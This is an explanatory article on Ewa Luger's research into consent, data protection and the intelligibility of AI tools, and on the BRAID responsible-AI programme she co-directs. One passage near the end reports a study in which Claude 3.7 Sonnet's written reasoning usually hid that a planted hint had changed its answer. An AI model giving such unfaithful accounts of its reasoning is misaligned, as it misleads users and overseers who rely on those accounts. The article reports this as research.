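# Ewa Luger on responsible AI and the BRAID programme

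## Who is Ewa Luger, and what did she find about consent and data protection?

Ewa Luger is professor of human-data interaction at the University of Edinburgh. She studies what people understand of the systems that collect and use data about them, and how designers could make those systems fairer. With the philosopher Shannon Vallor, she directs Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), a publicly funded UK programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on artificial intelligence, so she has some influence on which questions about AI British researchers pursue. She has also advised Microsoft and Meta, according to *Dr Ewa Luger*, an alumni page from Horizon CDT, the Nottingham doctoral centre where she trained.

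Luger's field is human-data interaction, the study of how people understand and control data about them and the systems that act on it. For example, someone may use a phone with ease but not know who receives their location from it. The field is an offshoot of human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how best to design them. Luger's work falls under responsible AI, a contested umbrella term for research, governance and practice that aim to make AI socially and morally acceptable. AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI, often with a focus on the most capable models and on loss of human control.

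Luger started her academic career late. According to her Edinburgh College of Art staff profile, *Ewa Luger*, she worked on digital exclusion for NIACE, a charity for adult learners, from 1999 to 2014. Her first degrees were in politics and international relations. She joined the Nottingham centre's first cohort in 2009 and received a PhD in computer science in 2014. She then went to Microsoft Research, with a fellowship at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, before moving to Edinburgh, where she became a full professor in 2022. She was also a consultant ethicist for Microsoft Research from 2016 to 2020, a connection relevant to her writing about the industry.

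Luger's years in charity work explain much of her later work. In *Dr Ewa Luger*, an interview with Edinburgh's Data-Driven Innovation programme, she recalled that many of the people she worked with struggled with basic computer skills and relied on someone else to complete essential tasks online. She compared their situation to *I, Daniel Blake*, Ken Loach's film about a joiner defeated by the online benefits system. She concluded that technology could be as much a barrier as a help. People in that position also agree to terms online, often through a helper, and it is unlikely that either of them has read those terms.

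### Terms that few people can read

Online services depend on informed consent, which means that a person agrees freely and understands what they are agreeing to. In *Consent for All*, a paper for CHI 2013, the main annual conference on human-computer interaction, Luger, Stuart Moran and Tom Rodden asked whether the usual documents make this understanding possible. They measured how hard it was to read the terms and conditions of UK energy suppliers, contracts that nearly every household has to sign.

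They used SMOG, the Simple Measure of Gobbledygook. The score is the square root of the number of words with three or more syllables in a sample of thirty sentences, plus a constant. Long words and long sentences both raise it. By this measure, the energy contracts were "far beyond what a functionally literate adult could be expected to understand", a finding repeated in the Behavioural Insights Team's literature review for the British government, *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019).

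The Nottingham group also built Literatin, a browser plug-in that scores how hard any company's terms are to read and compares them with well-known books. Richard Mortier, a computer scientist at Nottingham, ran Google's new terms through it in 2013 and got 15.48, which Quartz reported in *Google's new terms of service are harder to read than Beowulf*. *Beowulf* scored 13.9, the *Iliad* 15.3 and Facebook's terms 19.39. According to Literatin, 43% of adults in England could not read Google's terms. Luger said that a score of around 12 would make them readable to about 85% of the population.

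Those scores came from a demonstration separate from the energy study, and they are weak evidence. SMOG measures syllables and sentences, so a company could write "we may share what we know about you with our partners" and score well without telling the reader who the partners were. But the basic finding extends beyond British energy firms. Two law professors later ran two similar tests on 500 sign-up contracts from popular US websites, and 498 fell short of the recommended score, according to ABA Journal's *99% of website sign-up contracts are unreadable, study finds*.

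### One click for years of sensing

Also in 2013, Luger and Rodden published two papers, *Terms of Agreement* and *An Informed View on Consent for UbiComp*, about consent in pervasive or ubiquitous computing ("ubicomp"), which puts computers and sensors inside ordinary objects and rooms. Even a readable contract would not be enough in this setting. They argued that a single click at sign-up cannot establish consent for a system that senses continuously and out of sight. Luger's thesis took up the same problem. Researchers had already shown how weak consent was on the web, and she doubted that the web's model could move to pervasive systems at all, according to Horizon CDT's *Dr Ewa Luger (2009 cohort)*.

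Suppose a household installs a smart heating controller. One adult sets it up, scrolls to the bottom of the terms and taps "agree". The controller then records which rooms have people in them, say every five minutes, so that one tap covers 288 records a day and more than 100,000 a year. The family's teenager never agreed to this, and neither did the lodger who moved in later. A software update later lets the company use the same records to work out when the family sleeps. By then the adult has forgotten tapping "agree", and had not agreed to this new use anyway.

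Luger and Rodden instead wanted consent to be an ongoing process for as long as the system runs, so that people can see what it collects, revisit their decision and withdraw consent. In *An emerging tool kit for attaining informed consent in UbiComp*, Moran, Luger and Rodden (2014) called the existing methods outdated for such systems and introduced several new ones. In the heating example, ongoing consent might mean a light that shows when the controller is recording, a new request for consent before the company starts to infer when people are asleep, and a way for the lodger to switch off the sensor in their own room.

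Asking for consent continually can easily become disruptive. A family that has to answer a question every time a sensor does something new will soon tap "yes" to all of them, reducing consent to a click again. To address this, computer scientists led by m.c. schraefel at Southampton looked for forms of consent for connected devices that would be more meaningful and less disruptive, as the University of Southampton (2018) described. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has since taken up consent in the sector whose contracts Luger tested. Its *Consumer Consent Solution Final Impact Assessment* (2026) concerns a common system through which households would manage permission to use their energy data.

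### Does simpler text produce real consent?

Plainer terms would do little for the lodger, but they might improve consent at an ordinary sign-up if people opened the terms, which almost nobody does. The Behavioural Insights Team cites browsing records from 2007 in which US households opened the licence agreement in 63 of 131,729 visits to software retailers. In an experiment with mock websites, 9.4% of visitors opened the terms when they had the choice. Telling visitors that reading would take less than five minutes raised that to 19.8%, a large increase, though about four in five still didn't open them.

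Shorter agreements may help those who do look. In *Blind Consent?*, an older set of experiments that used a simulated music website, they raised both comprehension and the share of people who said no. If people refuse a contract more often when they can follow it, then some of those who agree to companies' long contracts would have refused had they understood the terms.

The best recent test is less encouraging. In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app and to decide whether to allow it. Every parent had to scroll through the same privacy policy. Some saw only plain text, while others got highlighting, plain-language explanations, short sections with a minimum reading time, or a recap in slides. Each parent then answered six questions about the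 policy and needed at least five right answers to pass.

The slide recap did best, but only 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed the quiz at the first attempt. After statistical correction, this was not a significant improvement on plain text. Requiring parents who failed to review the material and try again helped more, and 66.4% of them raised their score. In the three versions that let people consent whatever their score, 97.3% of those who had failed the quiz consented.

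That last figure covers only the parents who had not understood, so it doesn't prove that understanding makes no difference to what people choose. It does show that the "agree" button records much the same thing whether or not the person clicking it has understood. These parents also had an advantage over real users, because the software made them scroll to the end.

The other three versions prevented a parent who failed twice from consenting. This is the most direct way to make consent mean something, but it would shut out people who read poorly, the people for whom Luger worked at NIACE, from services they may need.

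Simplifying a consent form also doesn't help when the form omits something that matters, such as the right to withdraw. *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum* (2025), a study with unemployed people, distinguishes the difficulty of interpreting such a form from the difficulties of reading and understanding one. The British government's guide for businesses, the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms* (2019), covers how to present terms but not what they should contain.

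### Bringing the law to designers

If most people cannot protect themselves by reading, others have to do more to protect them, and Luger next studied the people who build the systems. The European Union was then drafting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its law on how organisations may handle information about identifiable people. The draft called for privacy "by design", which made designers partly responsible for meeting a law that lawyers had written for other lawyers. In *Playing the Legal Card*, Luger, Urquhart and colleagues (2015) tried to bridge the gap between designers and the law with ideation cards, a familiar design tool in which a team draws short prompts from a deck to generate ideas.

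To write the legal cards, they surveyed seven legal academics on four parts of the draft: explicit consent, notification of data breaches, the right to be forgotten, and privacy by design. One rejected the standard practice, saying "it is not informed consent to tick a box on a webpage". The finished deck had 35 cards in four suits. Ten cards described a system to build, ten a group of users, and ten a practical constraint such as low cost, while five covered regulation.

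A session took 30 minutes. In the standard version, a group drew six cards face down and turned over the system card first. They turned over the user card after 5 minutes, two constraint cards after 10, and two regulation cards after 15, which left 15 minutes to rework the design. The regulation cards came last so that the researchers could see whether a group had thought about data protection before being prompted to. Afterwards, each group ranked its cards by importance.

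Twenty-one designers, ranging from a first-year trainee to someone with 16 years in the field, took part in four groups. Only five, including a privacy specialist, had a working knowledge of data protection law. Eleven described their training as basic.

Three of the groups began to talk about protecting users' data as soon as they saw the system card. The exception was a group made up mostly of systems architects, who plan a system's technical structure. They had to design a car for ex-offenders or people on probation, which would take over if they drove badly. They decided early to keep the data inside the car to protect the company, reasoning that the police could not ask it for an ex-offender's location if it did not know it. When the consent card turned up, they proposed to project the terms on the windscreen and count starting the engine as agreement. One of them then remarked, "We've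 just designed the Ubicomp equivalent of terms and conditions haven't we?"

Another group, working on a health monitor for "everyone", designed a charm bracelet. Each bead stood for one type of data, and the wearer clipped it on to share that data and took it off to stop. This resembles the continuing consent described in Luger's earlier papers, but requires no reading.

So the designers did care about users, and they suggested sensible protections, such as local storage, without prompting. But most of them didn't see that the law was also meant to protect users. They treated regulation as a compliance matter for someone else to handle afterwards, and programmers and architects held this view most firmly. The law's details also surprised them, and one designer found the duty to report a breach, possibly within 24 hours, "quite scary". Their assumptions about users could also be crude. The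 group designing for people over 65, for example, expected them to be frail and forgetful.

### Do the cards change finished products?

All the participants told Luger and colleagues that they had learned something new about data protection, and every group ranked the regulation cards just behind the system and user cards. This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because no comparison group did the same exercise without the legal cards, and participants ranked the cards right after spending half an hour on an exercise built around the legal ones. The regulation cards made the most difference to the architects, a single group of five. The "everyone" card influenced the bracelet at least as much as the regulation cards did. Participants called the idea of involving designers in data protection "lovely in theory", and they wanted more legal detail than a card can hold.

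Luger and the legal scholar Lachlan Urquhart gave seminars on the method to the UK's data protection regulator, according to Horizon CDT's *New Information Privacy (by Design) Cards* (2016). The team also extended the deck to cover the whole GDPR. Urquhart then ran workshops in a range of organisations, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Regulatory challenges of emerging data drive technologies* (2017). Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Moral IT and Legal IT Decks* (2020) describes a later Legal-IT deck that covered five European legal frameworks, including cybersecurity.

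The spread of the cards doesn't show that they change products, though. To find that out, someone would have to follow teams with and without the cards through to release and compare what they shipped. Even keeping the records for such a comparison is hard. In *Card Mapper*, Darzentas, Velt and colleagues (2019) studied how to track ideation cards through a design process and saw a need to capture the cards that teams discard and the different ways people interpret the same card. For now, the evidence for the cards is mainly what designers said and sketched in workshops, which is a reasonable basis for using them in teaching but gives little reason to expect better products.

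### Consent when the data trains AI

AI makes the consent problem harder. Suppose that in its third year the heating company trains a model on its customers' records. No customer could have read about that use at sign-up, however plainly the terms were written, because the company had not yet thought of it. Withdrawing consent also gets harder, because deleting a family's records from the company's database does not undo their effect on a model it has already trained. The parents in the 2026 experiment were judging an ordinary learning app, and there is little reason to expect people to do better with a clause about model training.

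European law helps only partly. Ma and colleagues point out that the GDPR requires a company to prove consent, but the company mainly has to show that the person agreed, not that they understood particular terms. Often the company need not ask at all, because the GDPR also allows it to use personal data for its "legitimate interests", as long as people's rights do not outweigh them. Meta began training AI models on the public posts of adult users in the European Union on that basis in May 2025, and provided a form for anyone who objected. Under such an arrangement, the company can use people's posts unless they object, and clear wording helps only those who already know there is something to object to.

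## Can ordinary users understand the AI systems they use?

After her consent studies, which dealt with what people understand when they sign up to a system, Luger studied what they understand once they use one every day. For *Like Having a Really bad PA* (2016), she and Abigail Sellen, a colleague at Microsoft Research, interviewed 14 people between November 2014 and February 2015 about the voice assistants on their phones and tablets. These assistants were conversational agents, programs that carry out tasks through spoken dialogue.

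Nine men and five women took part, aged from 25 to 60 and nearly all British. They reported using an assistant regularly for at least a month. Ten used Apple's Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two people used both Siri and Google Now. The interviews, held by telephone or Skype, lasted between 19 and 49 minutes. Participants had to describe at least one use of the assistant step by step.

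All but one of the participants had started by playing with the assistant, asking for jokes and looking for "Easter eggs", the funny replies that programmers had planted for certain phrases. Play showed them what the assistant would respond to and usually led to longer use, but it also misled them. A well-timed joke made the program seem able to follow a conversation, and people without technical knowledge went on expecting it to. One participant, Sarah, swore that Siri had answered her sarcasm with sarcasm. She also compared it to a really bad PA, which gave the paper its title.

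When they moved on to real tasks, participants stopped using natural sentences and spoke slowly and clearly in keywords, and some changed their accent. After an important task had failed, usually two to six times, they made up their minds about the assistant. "Then I thought no, you're always going to be rubbish", Sarah said. They mostly kept using it for the weather, reminders and alarms, often while cycling, driving or looking after children. Many would not let it make a call, in case it rang the wrong person, and everyone wanted to check complex tasks on the screen.

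Half of the participants said they didn't know what their assistant could do. When a request failed, those with more technical knowledge tended to blame the software and try another wording, while the others tended to blame themselves, and some felt stupid. This may be the study's most important finding, because people who blame themselves for a failure have little reason to complain about the product.

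Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences were. The study excluded people who had quickly given up on assistants such as Siri, so it probably understates how often people quit. Four of the five women found that the assistant could not reliably recognise their voice, a more consistent problem than the men had, yet the paper's limitations section mentions no meaningful differences between genders.

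### One failed question about the weather

To explain these failures, Luger and Sellen drew on two ideas from Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and design writer. The gulf of execution is the gap between what a person wants to do and the actions a device accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the device has done and what the person can tell about it. Designers narrow these gulfs by making a device show its state in a form that is easy to find, easy to interpret and close to how people already think of the device.

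Allan, a PhD student, said that when he asked Siri about today's weather and then asked "what about tomorrow", it would offer to search the web for that phrase instead of giving him the next day's forecast.

The gulf of execution was the gap between the question Allan asked and the kind Siri could handle. Another person would have understood him, but Siri treated each request as a new one. He needed to say something like "weather tomorrow", but the phone didn't show him that.

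Siri's reply then left Allan facing the gulf of evaluation. The software might have misheard him, lost track of the earlier question or had no forecast for the next day. Depending on the cause, he should have spoken more clearly, repeated the word "weather" or looked elsewhere, but Siri could have offered a web search in any of these cases. Allan was one of the more technical participants and could make a good guess. Someone with less knowledge might have decided that Siri could only give today's weather.

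Luger and Sellen recommended that designers reveal how intelligent a system is and reconsider jokes that lead users to expect more than the software can do. They also wanted assistants to convey their abilities and limits before a task fails, and to give feedback that suits people whose hands and eyes are busy. In Allan's case, Siri could have told him aloud that it couldn't follow on from his last question and that he would have to give the whole request again. These recommendations are aims more than designs, and the researchers did not build or test an assistant that met them.

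### What chatbots have fixed

All this is now out of date as a description of the technology. Current chatbots accept ordinary sentences and keep track of what the user said earlier, so they can interpret "what about tomorrow" as a follow-up to a question about the weather. For many everyday tasks, the gulf of execution has almost disappeared.

The gulf of evaluation is in some ways wider with chatbots than with Siri. When Siri fell back on a web search, every participant recognised the failure. A chatbot that lacks a fact may guess in the same confident prose it uses for a correct answer, so the user often can't tell the two apart. Siri's users also learned to be cautious because it failed often and obviously, whereas someone who gets nineteen good answers from a chatbot and then a wrong one in the same tone doesn't learn this caution.

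The BBC gave four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) access to its articles and tested how well they handled the news. Senior journalists and editors reviewed the answers. Doyle reported in *BBC study revealing scale of AI-generated news inaccuracies is crucial checkpoint* that 51% of the answers had significant issues. Nearly one in five of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. The results were recent in March 2025, when Borchardt (2025) raised them with the head of the BBC's generative AI programme in *Q&A with Peter Archer*. AI companies have released several generations of models since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's error rates.

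The problem remains, according to *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), a report by the NCTJ, which accredits British journalism courses. Newsrooms told the NCTJ that AI was "notably making errors in many areas" and that material produced with AI was getting harder to verify. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they come from people whose job is to check facts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a news story at home has less training and may never open the original article.

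### An explanation for whom?

One possible remedy is to make the system explain its answers. Explainability is the ability of an AI system, or of tools applied to it, to give reasons for its outputs. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) distinguishes it from interpretability, which is sometimes defined as how far people, typically experts, can directly understand a model's internal workings.

Luger's work is mainly about intelligibility, which is whether a particular person can understand a system well enough to use, question or refuse it. *Power Asymmetries in Public Service Journalism*, a chapter by Jones, Jones and Luger based on research at the BBC, defines it as "comprehension that enables intentional action". Intelligibility therefore depends on the person as much as on the system, and an editor may not understand software that an engineer does.

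A newsroom program that suggests photographs for articles might pick a picture of a flooded street for a story about a storm. It might explain the choice by showing that the picture and the text have a similarity score of 0.91, and that "flood" and "street" contributed most to the score. If the program keeps choosing the wrong pictures, a developer can use this explanation to work out why.

The journalist, though, needs to know whether the photograph shows this storm or one from six years ago, and whether the program checks dates. A reader might want to know whether the picture is real, and who to complain to if it isn't. The explanation can be accurate and still not help either of them decide what to do.

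### Journalists guessing about AI

Luger studied this problem at the BBC with Bronwyn Jones, a researcher and part-time BBC journalist, and Rhianne Jones of the BBC's research department. For *AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* (2022), they analysed documents to find where BBC news production used AI, and interviewed 14 journalists about how they made sense of it. AI was increasingly widespread, but the journalists lacked an accurate idea of it and relied on "guesswork and imagination". They suspected it was all around them but couldn't point to examples in the tools they used.

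There were reasons for this besides a lack of curiosity. *Power Asymmetries* describes how simple interfaces hide the AI in tools such as transcription software, while suppliers keep their models secret and films lead people to think of AI as robots. Journalists who don't know that a tool uses AI can hardly question its output, but they may still take the blame for its mistakes.

Jones and colleagues wanted public broadcasters to build understanding among individuals, within the organisation and in the wider community. The later chapter's suggestions are more practical. They include measures that an explanation feature inside the software would not provide, such as a shared glossary, pairing editorial staff with technical staff, a person in each newsroom whom colleagues can ask about AI, and ways for journalists to reject a system or stop using it.

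The chapter draws on nine workshops as well as the interviews. The researchers observed that journalists changed their views on whether they could influence the technology only when they had time to discuss it together. That is plausible, but the chapter does not cite its data directly, and two of its three authors worked for the BBC when they wrote it. Their picture of the BBC has some independent support. Cools conducted 22 expert interviews in 2023 for *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* and found a gap between the BBC's principles on transparency and explainability and its practice.

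*AI 'Everywhere and Nowhere'* came out a few days before ChatGPT. Few journalists today would struggle to name an AI tool, and most UK journalists use AI for work every week, according to a Reuters Institute survey. But the gap in understanding remains. In August 2026, the NCTJ still found widespread reports that newsrooms were short of AI literacy.

### Scientists who could not start the software

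Luger also supervised Auste Simkute's doctoral research on professionals who use AI to make decisions. In *Explainability for experts* (2021), Simkute, Luger and colleagues found that current approaches to explanation are ineffective for these professionals. Some approaches can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when it is wrong, and to a loss of human expertise, according to *New Publication about Making Algorithms More Explainable*, a summary by the project's funder, PETRAS.

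*Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) proposes fitting explanations to the way experts make decisions. Its framework takes account of the person's expertise, the risk involved and the time available. An editor with two minutes before a bulletin might need only a warning that a picture has no date, while an investigative reporter with a week could use a full account of where the data came from. The framework comes from existing literature and workshops with interface designers, so it remains a proposal until someone tests whether experts who use it make better decisions.

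Even a well-designed explanation doesn't help someone who can't open the program. Simkute, Luger and colleagues (2024), in *It is there, and you need it*, studied a large research centre where scientists had more data than they could process by hand but made little use of the AI software their colleagues had built. Simkute spent four days in the office there. She interviewed five people on the development side, including the AI team's leader and the science director, and five scientists, all PhD students. She also asked the scientists to show her how they would use the software.

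Every scientist she observed struggled with the command line, where users type instructions instead of clicking. One called installation "absolute hell". Another, a student, had data full of biological information but had not been able to extract any of it. The student thought a day or two with someone who knew the software would have simplified the rest of the project, but was too proud to ask for help with something so basic.

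The developers assumed that scientists, or someone in their group, would have the computing skills to use the software. They had written documentation and expected anyone who was stuck to read it or get in touch. One developer admitted that their talks had covered what the software did rather than what it could do for the audience. When the team demonstrated the software on data scientists were already using, the scientists wondered why nobody had told them about it before.

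The two scientists who had worked with the AI team on their projects were more positive and more tolerant of faults. One said that in early meetings the chemists and developers seemed not to understand each other, and that communication took about three months of weekly meetings to improve. Simkute and colleagues recommended active help at the start, demonstrations relevant to the scientists' own work, and planned, regular collaboration.

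The study drew on ten interviews at one centre, so it can't show that these measures would work elsewhere. The two collaborators may also have been keener on the software to begin with. Still, the study identifies a problem that research on explanations can easily miss. Several of the scientists had not got far enough with the AI to see any of its reasoning, so distrust of that reasoning was not what kept them from using it.

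### When explanations raise trust but not judgement

The main objection to relying on explanations is that they can make people trust a system more without helping them to judge it. For example, the photograph program might make 100 suggestions, 80 good and 20 bad. Without explanations, an editor accepts 70 of the good ones and rejects 10 of the bad ones, making 80 correct decisions. With explanations, the editor accepts 78 of the good ones but rejects only 2 of the bad ones, which is still 80 correct decisions. The editor now accepts 96 suggestions instead of 80, and 18 of them are bad instead of 10.

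These numbers are invented, but the pattern is a real concern. *C-XAI*, a thesis on the design of explanations, concluded that people who receive explanations still fail, on average, to match their trust to the system's reliability. They can follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Simkute reached a similar view from the research literature, and noted that experts often find explanations frustrating and don't engage with them. An explanation can reassure people even if they don't read it, as a long privacy policy can.

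Chatbots add a further difficulty, because the reasoning they display may not be how they reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic has since replaced, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of these cases. In the others, a user who read the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

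Luger's approach partly addresses this problem, because intelligibility does not depend entirely on a system's explanation of its own workings. A journalist who knows that a chatbot sometimes invents quotations can check each one against the recording, whether or not the displayed reasoning is accurate. If intelligibility is defined by what people can do, researchers could test it better by counting how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones than by asking whether they feel informed. Luger's own studies mostly collected people's accounts of their experience. They are good evidence of where understanding fails, but they don't show that the proposed remedies improve judgement.

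Her remedies are also easier to apply at work than at home. According to its UKRI funding record, Simkute's doctoral project, *Ensuring Intelligibility in AI/Data-driven Tools and Experiences*, aimed to make algorithmic decisions intelligible to the people they affect, including those who use media content. The thesis concentrated on experts, who can turn to colleagues, training or an AI team. A member of the public who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a benefit claim usually has none of these.

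Institutions could do some of the checking for the public, as a broadcaster does when it vets a tool before using it in the news. But *Power Asymmetries* points out that many AI companies restrict access to the information needed to audit their models and can change those models whenever they like. Even an organisation as large as the BBC may therefore be unable to learn enough about a system to vouch for it.

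## What is BRAID, and what has it produced?

Most organisations that buy AI know less about it than the BBC does. BRAID, which Luger and Vallor have directed since 2022, is meant to help them by connecting people who study AI's effects with people who build, buy and regulate it. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a branch of the state research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), funds the programme.

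The programme began with an open call for someone to direct "Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem", as the AHRC then called it. According to UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, the director would have £3.5 million over three years and had to work with the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect society. The AHRC wanted a "step change" in how people saw and applied responsible AI, more public trust and acceptance, and wider use of the technology. Applicants had to explain how they would measure progress.

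Vallor and Luger were appointed together to lead BRAID. In Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Edinburgh Professors to lead multidisciplinary AHRC Programme on AI*, Luger said good practice already existed but was "rarely connected to the sites where innovation and change happen". Her team later found a small example of this gap at the research centre where scientists could not start the AI software their own colleagues had built.

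### The partners and the money

The published figures for BRAID's budget look inconsistent, mainly because they measure different things. The directors' own budget was £3.5 million, which included at least £288,000 a year for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The AHRC held separate money for research grants and put the whole first phase at £8.5 million. In February 2024 it added £7.6 million for a second phase, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. That makes £16.1 million, slightly more than the £15.9 million that BRAID now gives as its total. Rounding or a small later adjustment may explain the difference. BRAID's three largest research projects also share £3.5 million, according to Royal Holloway (2025), but this is separate from the directors' budget.

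The end dates differ too. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2022) expected the programme to finish in 2026, before the AHRC extended it. Design Informatics' *Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID)*, an Edinburgh page, gives November 2028. UKRI's *Bridging responsible AI divides (BRAID)* gives May 2029 and is probably the best guide because UKRI is the funder, though it also describes the programme as starting in October 2022 and lasting six years, which would mean it ends in October 2028.

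Edinburgh leads the programme, and the Ada Lovelace Institute helps to choose its themes, design its funding calls and bring its research to policymakers. The institute also sat on the panel that assessed the applicants to direct the programme. The BBC takes part through its research department. Bronwyn Jones, who studied BBC newsrooms with Luger, divides her time between BRAID and that department, according to Design Informatics' *Bronwyn Jones*. These close ties give researchers access to organisations that are using AI now, but they also leave the partners poorly placed to judge the programme independently.

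### From problem to result

BRAID's first ten projects were "scoping" projects, which shared £2.2 million and had six months from February 2024 to work out what responsible AI would mean in settings such as schools, museums and police forces. In May 2024 BRAID announced 17 fellowships worth £2.4 million, which pair academics with organisations outside universities, according to Edinburgh Innovations (2024). BRAID has since raised the number to 25, with partners including Microsoft and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted.

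Three "demonstrators" began three years of work in January 2025, each trying out an intervention in a real setting. The AHRC had planned about five. The directors' first budget, the scoping projects, the first 17 fellowships and the demonstrators account for about £11.6 million of the £15.9 million. BRAID has also funded seven joint projects between British and American researchers and commissioned seven artworks for *Tipping Point*, an exhibition at Edinburgh's festivals in August 2025.

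In CREAATIF, one of the scoping projects, David Leslie's team at Queen Mary University of London worked with creative workers whose employers and clients were adopting generative AI. Together they developed impact assessments, which are structured checks of whom a technology might harm. An assessment for an illustrator might cover whether a publisher's image generator will reduce commissions, and whether its developer trained it on the illustrator's own pictures. The early research suggested that these tools may already be harming British creatives more than helping them. This finding needs support from a larger study, because it comes from six months of work with people who had good reason to worry.

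Kate Wright, a media researcher at Edinburgh, used a £167,000 fellowship to study how public broadcasters choose AI tools. She interviewed 13 public media organisations on five continents in 2024 and 2025, and the Public Media Alliance (2025) published her report. The broadcasters put data privacy and national security first, according to *Public service media put security first when choosing AI tools*, because they feared cyberattacks and political interference. In Luger's work at the BBC, the main worry was that staff could not understand or audit a supplier's model. Given Wright's findings, a broadcaster might also refuse a tool it understands because of where the data goes.

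One of the demonstrators concerns artworks and their archives. Marco Gillies and Clarice Hilton of Goldsmiths are working with disabled dancers on part of it, according to Goldsmiths' *Computing researchers partners on responsible AI demonstrator projects*. Virtual reality and motion capture are often designed for a standard body, so a system designed to track two moving legs may misread a dancer in a wheelchair. Dancers and technologists are making interactive performances together and working out what technical and emotional support the dancers need. The funding lasts until the end of 2027, so it is too early for a final result.

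### Where the label came from

BRAID's main publication on responsible AI is *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025), a history of the subject from the 1950s onwards. Tollon and Vallor set out to map what different groups mean by "responsible AI" and what divides them. Luger is not an author.

Tollon and Vallor distinguish four dimensions of responsible AI: an interdisciplinary research agenda, a stated ambition for governance, a desired type of product, and a broad community of people with a stake in the technology. A hospital that buys software to decide which patients to see first would encounter all four. Researchers study whether such software treats patients fairly, the hospital writes a policy on its use, the supplier sells a product it describes as responsible, and the software's decisions affect patients and nurses. The hospital can have an excellent policy and still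 buy a poor product, which is one reason people arguing about "responsible AI" so often misunderstand each other.

The label "responsible AI" dates from 2017, when AI companies and large consultancies adopted it as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for work on making their products more acceptable. Academics were already using "AI ethics", but Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies preferred "responsible" because ethics raises open-ended questions about justice and how to live, while responsibility can mean following the right process with the right checklist. This is plausible, but they infer it from how companies used the word and don't cite any company explaining its choice.

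### Lessons from the first wave

The history ends with seven lessons. Two, on narrowly technical approaches and on public trust, are part of the directors' wider argument about AI safety. The other five are mostly about why good principles have achieved so little.

AI keeps changing, so a fixed framework or toolkit soon goes out of date. Tollon and Vallor want more monitoring and incident reporting after release. For example, a check of the smart heating controller before sale would have missed the later update that changed what the company did with its records.

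They also want developers to involve people whom AI affects even if they never use it. They argue that no company's principles brought the rollout of generative AI into line with the interests of artists and writers. BRAID has started to apply this lesson to its grants. A call for up to £200,000 to improve deaf people's access to festivals requires every team to include a deaf-led organisation, according to Edinburgh Festival City's *New programme to support AI and access at the Edinburgh Festivals* (2026).

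Even if everyone on a team wants a safe product, the team may still release a harmful one. Tollon and Vallor imagine a product team that has safety concerns, but whose leader can win promotion only by rushing the product to market. The remedy is to change what the company rewards and whom it holds to account, which is much harder than training the team in ethics.

Their next lesson is that responsible AI has to deal with politics, economics and culture as well as ethics and law. Copyright law, for example, has so far done little to steer AI development. Elsewhere in the study they cite *A Mulching Proposal*, a satirical 2019 paper about an algorithm that selects elderly people to turn into slurry. Its fictional designers make the algorithm fair, accountable and transparent, but it is still monstrous because those tests don't cover whether anyone should build it.

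Finally, Tollon and Vallor describe responsible AI as an ecosystem to tend rather than a problem to solve. The metaphor shows how much companies, regulators, workers and the natural environment depend on one another, and it discourages hoping for a permanent fix. It is less useful when something goes wrong, because it doesn't identify who is responsible. If the hospital's software harms a patient, the patient needs to know which organisation will apologise and pay compensation.

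These lessons are a reading of history by two people inside the programme, and most of the BRAID projects they cite had not yet produced results. Tollon and Vallor planned a second part, to begin in 2025, in which policymakers and practitioners would explain what they do in practice. It is unclear whether that part has come out, and UKRI's page on BRAID, updated in October 2026, lists neither part.

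### Is "responsible AI" ethics-washing?

Critics of the label worry about ethics-washing, the use of ethical talk as cover for conduct that doesn't change. Tollon and Vallor take the charge seriously and supply much of the evidence for it. They note that only half of 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines had taken any concrete steps to apply them. In 2020, Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, partly in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. (Tollon and Vallor date this to late 2021 in their main text, but correctly to 2020 in their timeline.) Microsoft later laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, though it kept an Office of Responsible AI.

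Someone could make a similar charge against BRAID. The goals in the 2022 call included greater adoption and public acceptance of AI, which the industry also wants. Microsoft is a fellowship partner, and Luger used to consult for its research arm. A programme with those goals and connections could easily drift into reassuring people.

The landscape study's answer is that responsible AI avoids ethics-washing when practitioners admit which problems nobody yet knows how to fix and give affected people a say from design through to monitoring. The call also asked the directors to build trust "where it is justified", which is a better aim than acceptance. BRAID also funds work by people who are plainly not promoting the industry. Dan McQuillan, a Goldsmiths academic on the demonstrator about AI's environmental impact, said data centres were "set to spread like a rash across the UK".

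So the charge is stronger against the label than against BRAID's research. But funding critics doesn't stop a company from citing its BRAID partnership in its publicity. Publishing what each partner changed as a result of the partnership would be the best protection against that.

### Has BRAID changed policy or practice?

BRAID's policy work includes a response in February 2025 to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI. The government had proposed to let developers train models on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Thousands of other people and organisations also responded, so the submission is little evidence of BRAID's influence. The programme is also linked to the culture department through Jones, who studied the risks that generative AI poses for journalism as a policy fellow there before she joined BRAID. Her fellowship brought research close to Luger's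 to officials, but that falls short of changing policy.

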